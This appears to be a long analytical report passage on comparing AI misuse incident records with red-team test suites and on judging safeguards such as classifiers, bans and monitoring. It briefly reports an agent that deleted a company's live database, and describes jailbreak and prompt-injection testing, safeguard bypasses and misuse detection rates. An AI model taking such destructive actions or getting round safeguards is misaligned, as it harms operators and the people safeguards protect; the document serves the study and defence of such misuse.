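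Of the 65 prompts, 37 concern cheating or other academic dishonesty. A filter built to catch violence and crime could reasonably let through a request for help with a science exam, so the result mostly shows that Kong and the filters' makers disagree about what is unsafe. Kong also reviewed 90 child-safety incidents and found that most fell into categories that expert guidelines already listed. In her study, incidents were more useful for making tests realistic than for discovering new kinds of harm.

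The last step is to check the new tests against incidents the test writers had not seen. Suppose the invented developer writes its tests in June and then collects the 12 incidents that become public by December. The old suite has a test in the right cell for six of them, and the new suite for nine. Incidents should be divided by when they became public, because nobody writing tests in June could have known about a March incident that came to light in August.

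A team could score 12 out of 12 without learning anything from incidents by putting one test in every cell, so the rise from six to nine needs a comparison. A fairer check is whether the new tests do better than the same number written by experts who had not read the incident record.

### Simple misuse and sophisticated attacks

The best-known early study of misuse cases is Google's *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, found using a tool that monitors social media and news sites and a manual search. Its taxonomy separates tactics that exploit what an AI system can do, such as impersonating someone, from attacks on the system itself, such as corrupting its training data.

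Nearly nine in ten cases were of the first kind, and most required little technical skill. Manipulating public opinion accounted for 27% of the tactics recorded, making money from products and services for 21%, and fraud for 18%. Marchal and colleagues call these shares of cases, but their table counts tactics, and one case can involve several. The most common combination was impersonation for fraud, with 22 entries. The collection includes the Arup theft.

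The same table includes 30 attacks on AI systems, 28 of which were research demonstrations. The two exceptions were a tool that lets artists make their images unusable for AI training and a chatbot altered to remove its restrictions. Researchers were therefore demonstrating attacks that were rarely reported in real use, while fraudsters were cloning voices with ordinary commercial products. Marchal and colleagues caution that real attacks on AI systems may have gone unreported. The study is also dated, since it ends before AI agents began to carry out break-ins.

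### Harms that content filters miss

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents, mostly from the AIID, and kept the 68 for which enough of the conversation with the chatbot was public. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaves well. They then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models asked to act as moderators. A good system would flag all 68 originals and none of the corrected versions.

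| System | Originals flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |

(The table uses counts because the false positive rates in the paper divide false alarms by all flags instead of by all corrected conversations. For LLM Guard, the paper gives 40%, but 35 out of 68 is 51%.)

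The specialised systems did badly, partly because they were designed to catch other harms. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter can't detect without access to the facts. Only 15% were due to deliberate abuse, so the results are weak evidence of how well these systems stop misuse. The language models also had an advantage, because their instructions listed the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents, and GPT-4o had drafted the corrected versions it later judged. Newer incidents would have been a harder test.

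### Victims who never use the system

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues more broadly from its 1,331 child-related incidents that model tests alone can't anticipate the harms children most often suffer. Its coders gave each incident one main cause. They attributed 779 to how people or institutions deployed and governed the system, 297 to misuse or abuse, 196 to the model's own behaviour, and 59 to the handling of private data.

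These figures make the claim plausible but don't prove it, because the study never codes or runs a benchmark. A test might well have covered some of the 297 misuse cases. The causes are also uncertain, because two coders reached an agreement of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they had particular trouble separating malicious from improper use.

The individual cases are more useful for designing tests. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so a test for harm to its users would have missed them. In other cases the harm built up over months of conversation, and no single message had to break a rule. Both problems show up as empty cells only if a team codes the victim and the length of the interaction as well as the topic.

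### Many tests of one thing

A large number of tests doesn't guarantee broad coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of public events involving AI agents and compares them with InjecAgent, a well-known benchmark. InjecAgent's designers combined each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacks to produce 1,054 cases, all of which test whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

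Kumar and colleagues sort their records into 12 categories by the part of a system involved, such as a browser agent or an agent's memory. The 1,054 cases fall into only three of them, even on a generous reading that treats each simulated tool as a real product of the matching type.

The registry also contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as a programming agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database. InjecAgent has no test for these. But they are malfunctions, so the nine categories that InjecAgent leaves out matter more to someone studying misuse.

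Kumar and colleagues record whether each case caused actual harm. In 285 of the 487 records, researchers had demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, and only five of those involved harm. The other 202 were real-world attacks or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. An analyst who counted all 487 as incidents would largely be comparing red-team tests with other tests. The registry's compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps, but they publish their coding rules and advise against using their counts to set priorities.

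Narrow coverage is common elsewhere too. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with fixed prompts or triggers. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and in 166 (79%) the main result is a pass or fail rate.

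### Gaps that incidents may not reveal

A missing language is hard to spot because both records may lack it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a version of Meta's Llama model 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. None of the answers was unsafe when the requests were in English. Gaikwad then machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe.

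The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because a small AI model did all the labelling and no native speaker checked the answers. Machine translation may also have weakened some requests, in which case properly localised ones would produce more unsafe answers.

Automated red teaming would not have found this gap if its designers had set it to search in English. It searches a given list of harms faster than people can, but it doesn't find harms that are missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with the early history of bank security. Cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics that protected cash machines, until Ross Anderson's 1993 survey showed that almost all the fraud came from faulty installation, poor procedures and human error.

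Cryptographers learned from incidents what they had missed, but incidents may not reveal a gap in language coverage, because AI incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. If a cross-tabulation has no entries for Yoruba in either column, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Finding such a gap requires people who know the language and the place, or at least a probe like Gaikwad's, which took about two hours on a laptop.

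### Attacks that no category describes

A good match between incidents and tests can mislead if both rely on the same incomplete list. Guru and colleagues studied banned hacking accounts and found that everything they observed fitted an existing ATT&CK technique. A red team that tested all of those techniques would have reported complete coverage.

But ATT&CK had no code for the way the espionage group's AI agent linked techniques into whole attacks. Testing the steps one at a time doesn't show whether a model will carry out the sequence. For example, looking for weaknesses in a network is normal work for a security engineer, so a model may reasonably agree to it, but the agent can then use what it finds to cause harm.

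Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques. Until a catalogue has them, an analyst can add two fields to both lists, one for how many steps the AI carried out in a row and one for whether a person or the AI chose the next step. These fields would distinguish the espionage campaign from an account that used the same techniques but asked for one script at a time.

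The gap may already be smaller. The study used version 18 of ATT&CK, but MITRE had released version 19 five weeks before the study came out, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April. Version 20, released on 13 October, added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, and an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Anyone who repeats the comparison should first recode the incidents with version 20.

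Testing whole sequences is becoming more urgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that, according to Google, attackers increasingly use software that coordinates several AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Most of the individual methods, such as using stolen passwords, are familiar, but attackers now use them faster and at a larger scale.

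### Surveillance and conventional weapons

On the day Anthropic published its September 2026 threat report, it also published new tests in two of the areas the report covers. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) notes that cyberattacks and biology are among the best-studied kinds of misuse, although most conflict involves neither.

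In one surveillance test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. The 200 tasks used invented posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

In another test, models had to work out where 6,000 outdoor photographs were taken. The best model's median error was 37 km. The top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. In a third test, models tried to locate the homes of 1,697 people from a week of their old tweets. For 135 of these people (8%), at least one of six models came within a kilometre, but Anthropic regards 23 of those results as mostly lucky guesses.

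In the weapons tests, the models wrote flight software for simulated drones. Claude Opus 5's software got the drone to a vehicle on 80% of launches in the easiest setting and 20% across all nine settings. No model was reliable in the hardest settings.

These tests only partly match the recorded misuse. The table compares them with the case of the Yemeni weapons group and with three surveillance cases described in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

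| Recorded misuse | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant in Mali built a system that compiles dossiers from mobile operators' data | Linking accounts | Building the system, and telephone data |
| Iranian actors built a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks | Linking accounts | Building the tool that collects the data |
| A Chinese religious affairs office produced thousands of investigations a month | Linking accounts | Work on that scale over months |
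| A group in Yemen developed a guided rocket and missiles | Drone flight software | Rockets, missiles and real hardware |

All four gaps concern the task or the scale, so a list of the topics tested would show surveillance and weapons as covered. There may be good reasons to leave some of the gaps open. Anthropic is wary of further testing how well models can identify people, and a realistic test of a missile would be dangerous.

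The tests also measure what models can do, not whether the public service would refuse to do it. Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. Their publication date does not prove that these areas were blind spots before, since a company may test something privately for years. The order of events is clearer for safeguards, because Anthropic added classifiers to block weapons work after it found people misusing Claude for it.

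### Heavily tested harms with few recorded cases

The invented table also contains the opposite mismatch, with 60 tests for biological weapons and no incidents. The real record includes Anthropic's five biological cases, but the intent was unclear in all of them, so an analyst could enter either five or zero for incidents.

A low number has several possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

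| Explanation | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few people try | Few blocked requests in developers' logs |
| People try, but safeguards stop them | Many blocked requests and little sign of the same people succeeding elsewhere |
| People succeed in secret | Evidence from police, intelligence agencies or seized computers |
| Models don't help enough | Poor results in trials without safeguards |

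More than one of these explanations can be true, and the incident count alone isn't enough to determine which are. Only the first and last suggest that testers have been overcautious, and even that conclusion could change with the next model.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, makes this mismatch easy to find for attacks on AI systems themselves. Since September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it has labelled each technique as feasible (shown to work in research), demonstrated (shown to work in a realistic exercise) or realized (used by a real attacker). A red team can start with any realized technique it has never tested. If it has many tests for techniques that nobody has used outside research, those tests may be sensible preparation or may only reflect what researchers find interesting.

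### The objection from rare catastrophes

Critics of incident-based testing can point out that incident records contain only misuse that has already happened and been detected. If the invented developer distributed its tests in proportion to incidents, it would devote 21 of every 40 to fraud and none to biological weapons, leaving it unprepared for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it will not happen in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Four years without a case, roughly the time since chatbots came into wide use, would not rule out even a 50% annual risk, because there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no cases in that time.

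Weighting tests by how often people make a request has the same flaw. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, this gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 11 in a million queries, for self-harm, and 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 69 in a million, for hate speech. These figures are a better guide to everyday exposure than the refusal rates, which are nearly the same for both categories. But a request that only one user in a billion makes would get almost no weight, however much harm that user could do with the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also want benchmarks to account for severity.

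The best reply is that red teams should use incidents to add tests, never to remove them. Le Jeune and colleagues, who built their whole dataset from incidents, say it needs to be combined with theory-based tests, which can identify a risk before it harms anyone. Under this rule, red teams would add fraud tests in response to the nine fraud cases in the invented table and keep the 60 tests for biological weapons.

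Testers' time is limited, so if the rule only ever adds tests to the suite, they will eventually have to skip something. The rule works better for kinds of harm than for individual prompts. A team that can't run all 1,054 InjecAgent cases could run ten of the 62 attacks on each of the 17 tools, which would cut the work by 84% and still cover every tool.

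## Judging safeguards from incident records

A developer that finds a gap in its tests will often add a safeguard, such as a new classifier, and then has to find out whether it works. A drop in recorded incidents doesn't show this by itself, because the count leaves out the attempts that the safeguard blocked, the misuse that nobody noticed, and the people who moved to another model. Better monitoring can also raise the count, because the developer finds more cases.

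### The figures an evaluator needs

Suppose a developer introduces a classifier to stop fraudsters from using its chatbot, and improves its monitoring at the same time. An attempt succeeds if the chatbot gives the fraudster the help they want. The table shows invented figures for the six months before these changes and the six months after.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at fraud | 1,000 | 1,000 |
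| Attempts blocked | 400 | 700 |
| Successes detected | 60 | 120 |
| Successes missed (estimate) | 540 | 180 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false alarms) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time to detect a success | 30 days | 10 days |

If successful misuse attempts fall from 600 to 300 after a developer adds a classifier, but the share the developer detects rises from 10% to 40%, recorded cases double from 60 to 120. Someone who saw only the recorded cases would conclude that the classifier had failed.

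Faster detection also limits the harm in each case. If every fraudster cheats one person a day until the developer finds them, the 60 cases detected in the first period have about 1,800 victims, or 30 each, and the 120 in the second have about 1,200, or 10 each.

The amount of successful misuse that monitoring missed is the hardest figure to get, because it depends on what share of misuse the monitoring detects. Tips from outsiders can help estimate that share. Anthropic, for example, first identified an account that produced propaganda for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. If outsiders report 20 cases to a developer and its monitoring had already flagged eight of them, the monitoring probably detects about 40% of the cases that outsiders can see. The share could be quite different for misuse that leaves no public trace.

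Some blocked requests are legitimate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's new safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they trigger in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 involves misuse, then only one in 500 triggered sessions involves misuse, even if the safeguards catch every case. A developer therefore has to check a sample of blocked requests by hand to estimate how many were attempts at misuse and how many were false alarms.

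Incident records need to count attempts and people separately. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Closing them all would count as 29 bans but affect only one person, who might open another account.

### People who move to another model

The table covers only one company's service. Suppose that after the classifier blocks 300 more attempts, 200 of the fraudsters try another company's model and 150 succeed. The first company's records would not include those 150 successes, so they would show a 50% drop, while successes across both services would fall by only 25%, from 600 to 450.

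Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case of such displacement. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to use Fable's answers to hacking problems to train its own model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They were right about Opus 4.6, which had no safeguards that block hacking requests, as Anthropic had noted when it launched Fable.

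This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards worked against one determined, well-funded user. It is much weaker evidence that they reduced total distillation, because Zhipu got its answers from the other American company's model instead and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

Safeguards that push users to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. That estimate is plausible for Claude's contribution, but Anthropic's logs would not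 show whether the researcher also used a strong model from another company.

### No recorded misuse of Fable or Mythos

None of the misuse cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation, apparently by Zhipu. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some safeguards removed for approved organisations. The lack of other cases could mean that Fable's safeguards and the restrictions on Mythos prevented misuse, but it could also be because the models were available for only part of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

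| Model | Who could use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | From 7 April |
| Fable 5 | The general public | 9 to 12 June, and from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Approved organisations | From 9 to 12 June, and for some US organisations again after 26 June |

Fable 5 was therefore public for about 65 of the 274 days in the period. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. After the relaunch, subscribers were due to pay separately for Fable from 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The charge would have reduced ordinary use, but it would not have deterred criminals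 with stolen keys. Misuse that began in August may also have been discovered too late to be included in the report.

Mythos had very few users, and Anthropic had chosen them. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 April that a group of technology and security companies would get the preview to strengthen their defences. Anthropic named partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. That brought the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Such organisations would probably have misused the model very little even without safeguards.

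Some evidence suggests that the access restrictions mattered. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. So a lack of interest doesn't fully explain why no misuse was recorded.

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen accounts and finds no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This statistical shortcut is called the *rule of three*. It works because the chance of finding no misuse in n accounts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. With 1,000 accounts and a rate of 0.3%, that chance is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is even lower for any higher rate.

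The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. If the reviewer detects only a share d, the limit becomes:

p = 3 / (n × d)

Suppose Anthropic had reviewed 1,000 Fable accounts, found no misuse, and could detect half of all misuse. The upper limit on the misuse rate would be 3 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.6%. At that limit, 6,000 of a million Fable users would have misused it. If Anthropic could detect only 10% of misuse, the upper limit would be 3%. In both cases, the true rate could also be zero.

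Investigators seldom review accounts at random. They usually look at accounts that a classifier has flagged, and finding no misuse among those is stronger evidence than the formula suggests. But if one person can hold 29 accounts, 1,000 accounts represent fewer than 1,000 independent users, and the limit should be higher.

If none of 200 organisations with access to Mythos misused it, the same rule would put the upper limit on the misuse rate at 3/200, or 1.5%. With perfect detection, Anthropic could be sure that none of those 200 had misused the model, but if it admitted 1,000 similar organisations, it could not rule out that 15 of them would.

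Nobody can calculate a limit for Fable without knowing how many accounts Anthropic reviewed and what share of misuse it detects. Until those figures are known, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence about the safeguards, and Zhipu's decision to give up is better evidence.

### Four ways to study a safeguard

The simplest study compares misuse before and after a safeguard changes, but other things usually change too, such as the number of users. Fable's relaunch is especially hard to study this way. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, so Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Fable had been public for only three days before its suspension, so there was hardly any earlier misuse to compare with.

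Before-and-after comparisons work better when the evaluator controls what goes into the model. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, ran its coding tests on Fable before the suspension and again after the relaunch. Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for reorganising existing code fell from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*. BridgeMind says the new safeguards pass too many tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, which answers when a classifier blocks Fable. Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests. A count of the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 would show whether the switch in models explains the whole fall.

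A developer can also introduce a safeguard in stages. It might randomly choose half of its accounts to get a new classifier in March, give it to the other half in June, and compare the two halves in April and May. Growth in AI use should affect both halves equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

Displacement can still distort this comparison. Suppose each half would have had 100 successful frauds without the classifier. The classifier blocks 60 in the protected half, but 40 of those fraudsters open new accounts in the unprotected half and succeed there. The developer sees 40 successes in the protected half and 140 in the other, which looks like a 71% reduction, but the total has fallen by only 10%, from 200 to 180. A developer would also be reluctant to leave half its accounts without safeguards against biological weapons misuse, so this design is better suited to fraud or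 spam.

Comparing a protected model with an unprotected one is easiest in the laboratory. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so if they perform differently on the same hacking test, the safeguards are the likely reason. Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when its classifiers blocked responses, though nobody tried to evade them in that test. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known techniques for bypassing safeguards, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

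The same comparison would be misleading if it used recorded misuse. Approved organisations use Mythos, whereas anyone can use Fable, so fewer incidents with Mythos would not show that removing safeguards makes a model safer.

Comparisons with other models can show how much a bypass matters. In one case, the Amazon researchers got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration. The bypass therefore gave little uplift in that case, though the technique might have been more useful on a harder problem.

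A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers pose as criminals on the live service, without telling the investigators which accounts are the testers'. The share of these accounts that the investigators find is an estimate of the detection rate, and the average time they take to find them is an estimate of the time to detection.

In the fraud example, the detection rates of 10% and 40% could come from 50 planted accounts in each period, of which the investigators found five before the change and 20 after. With so few tests, the 95% ranges are wide, at 3% to 22% and 26% to 55%. The 60 recorded cases before the change could then represent anything from 275 to 1,800 successes, and the 120 after it 220 to 455. Successes may not have fallen at all. With 500 planted accounts in each period and the same detection rates, the ranges narrow to about 460 to 800 and 270 to 340,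 and the fall is clear. (These ranges ignore chance variation in the number of recorded cases.)

Tests with planted misuse probably make monitoring look better than it is, because testers imitate methods they already know. Their great advantage is that testers don't have to wait for real harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends forward-looking tests to insurers for a related reason. It estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so models based on past losses will always lag behind.

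### Incidents in a misuse safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a would-be offender would need. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester takes. Real bans would interrupt the testers' work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them, and adds to their recorded time the time a banned user would need to get back in, which a separate team measures.

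The developer enters the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which compares the effort needed with the effort that offenders are willing to make. The uplift model estimates the risk with the protected AI model and subtracts the risk that would exist if the AI model had never been released. The developer releases the AI model only if the difference is below its limit.

Suppose the testers need 40 hours to get their answers, would have been banned three times, and would have needed 20 hours to recover from each ban, for a total of 100 hours. If hardly any offenders would spend more than 60 hours trying, the safeguards look adequate. Then the developer catches someone who regained access two hours after a ban. If this is typical, the total is only 46 hours, and the safeguards no longer look adequate. A single incident can change the assessment in this way even if it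 harmed nobody.

The September 2026 report contains several cases that would challenge assumptions like those in the example.

| Assumption | Recorded case that challenges it |
|---|---|
| The model adds risk only by helping novices, who have little experience and less than $30,000 | Working virologists sought help with research that could make viruses more dangerous |
| A ban costs the user a lot of time | The operator of the virologists' AI platform had access again within days |
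| The test requests represent what offenders would ask | Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons |
| The developer can correct a problem within a month | The virologists could still reach Claude through other services after the bans in May |

None of these cases refutes Clymer and colleagues' safety case, because the developer in it is fictional and has strict identity checks. Nor does Anthropic assert that the scientists meant harm. But a real developer that relied on similar assumptions would have to revise them or explain why the cases don't apply. The $30,000 limit is also less reassuring because the activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen keys may have used far more computing power than they could have afforded.

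Incident records can rarely confirm the assumptions in a safety case. Suppose a safety case claims that no more than one serious attempt in 10,000 succeeds. By the rule of three, the developer would need perfect detection and a record of 30,000 serious attempts with no successes to support this from incidents alone. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so a developer is unlikely to observe 30,000 of them.

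Zhipu's case comes closer to confirming the assumption that people give up when safeguards take too much effort to bypass. If a large company decided that getting past Fable's safeguards wasn't worth the trouble, many novices would probably decide the same. But Zhipu had a good alternative, and someone without one might have kept trying.

Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to keep testing after release, and to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. They use one month as a placeholder for how long a fix might take. Anthropic had its new Fable classifier ready 18 days after the export controls took effect, which is within that month. But Fable was offline the whole time, so this doesn't show that the company could have contained a serious bypass while people were using the model.

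### What developers changed and whether it worked

Anthropic says it used its investigations to improve its safeguards, and it names several changes. The table lists these changes alongside the evidence Anthropic has published about their effect.

| What prompted the change | Change | Published evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| 832 banned hacking accounts | Updated classifiers to detect the highest-risk users | No figures |
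| Six weapons cases | New classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives | No figures |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Stronger classifiers and identity checks | No figures |
| Amazon's report of a bypass | A new classifier for Fable | Blocks that technique in over 99% of cases |

Guru and colleagues also describe safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, in real time. Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for work that both attackers and defenders do. The study cannot show how well these measures work, because it covers accounts that Anthropic had already banned and has no later period to compare them with.

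Access rules for biology have changed even more. Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is cautious because the models are getting better at science and it is concerned that well-resourced malicious actors want help with dangerous research. It also keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. That should help with cases like the chikungunya platform, which used a service that kept no record of content. After studying its five biological cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support this conclusion, because a classifier can't reliably tell from a technical question whether a scientist means harm. However, they don't show how well such programmes would keep out malicious users.

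The figure of over 99% is the only result in the table, and it is narrow. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop one known technique, so its success against that technique is little evidence of how well it would stop a new one. Broader tests are more informative. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are extraordinarily strong.

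These results all come from tests, as do those of the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues, in which added safeguards brought a model back below the threshold for uplift. None of them shows that successful misuse fell after a change.

One of the few field results concerns an Iranian user who was developing malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. A refusal rate for one person can't show whether a safeguard improved. For its new weapons classifiers, Anthropic could start by reporting what share of requests from confirmed weapons developers it blocked before and after it introduced the classifiers, how long it took to find those users, and how many planted tests it missed.
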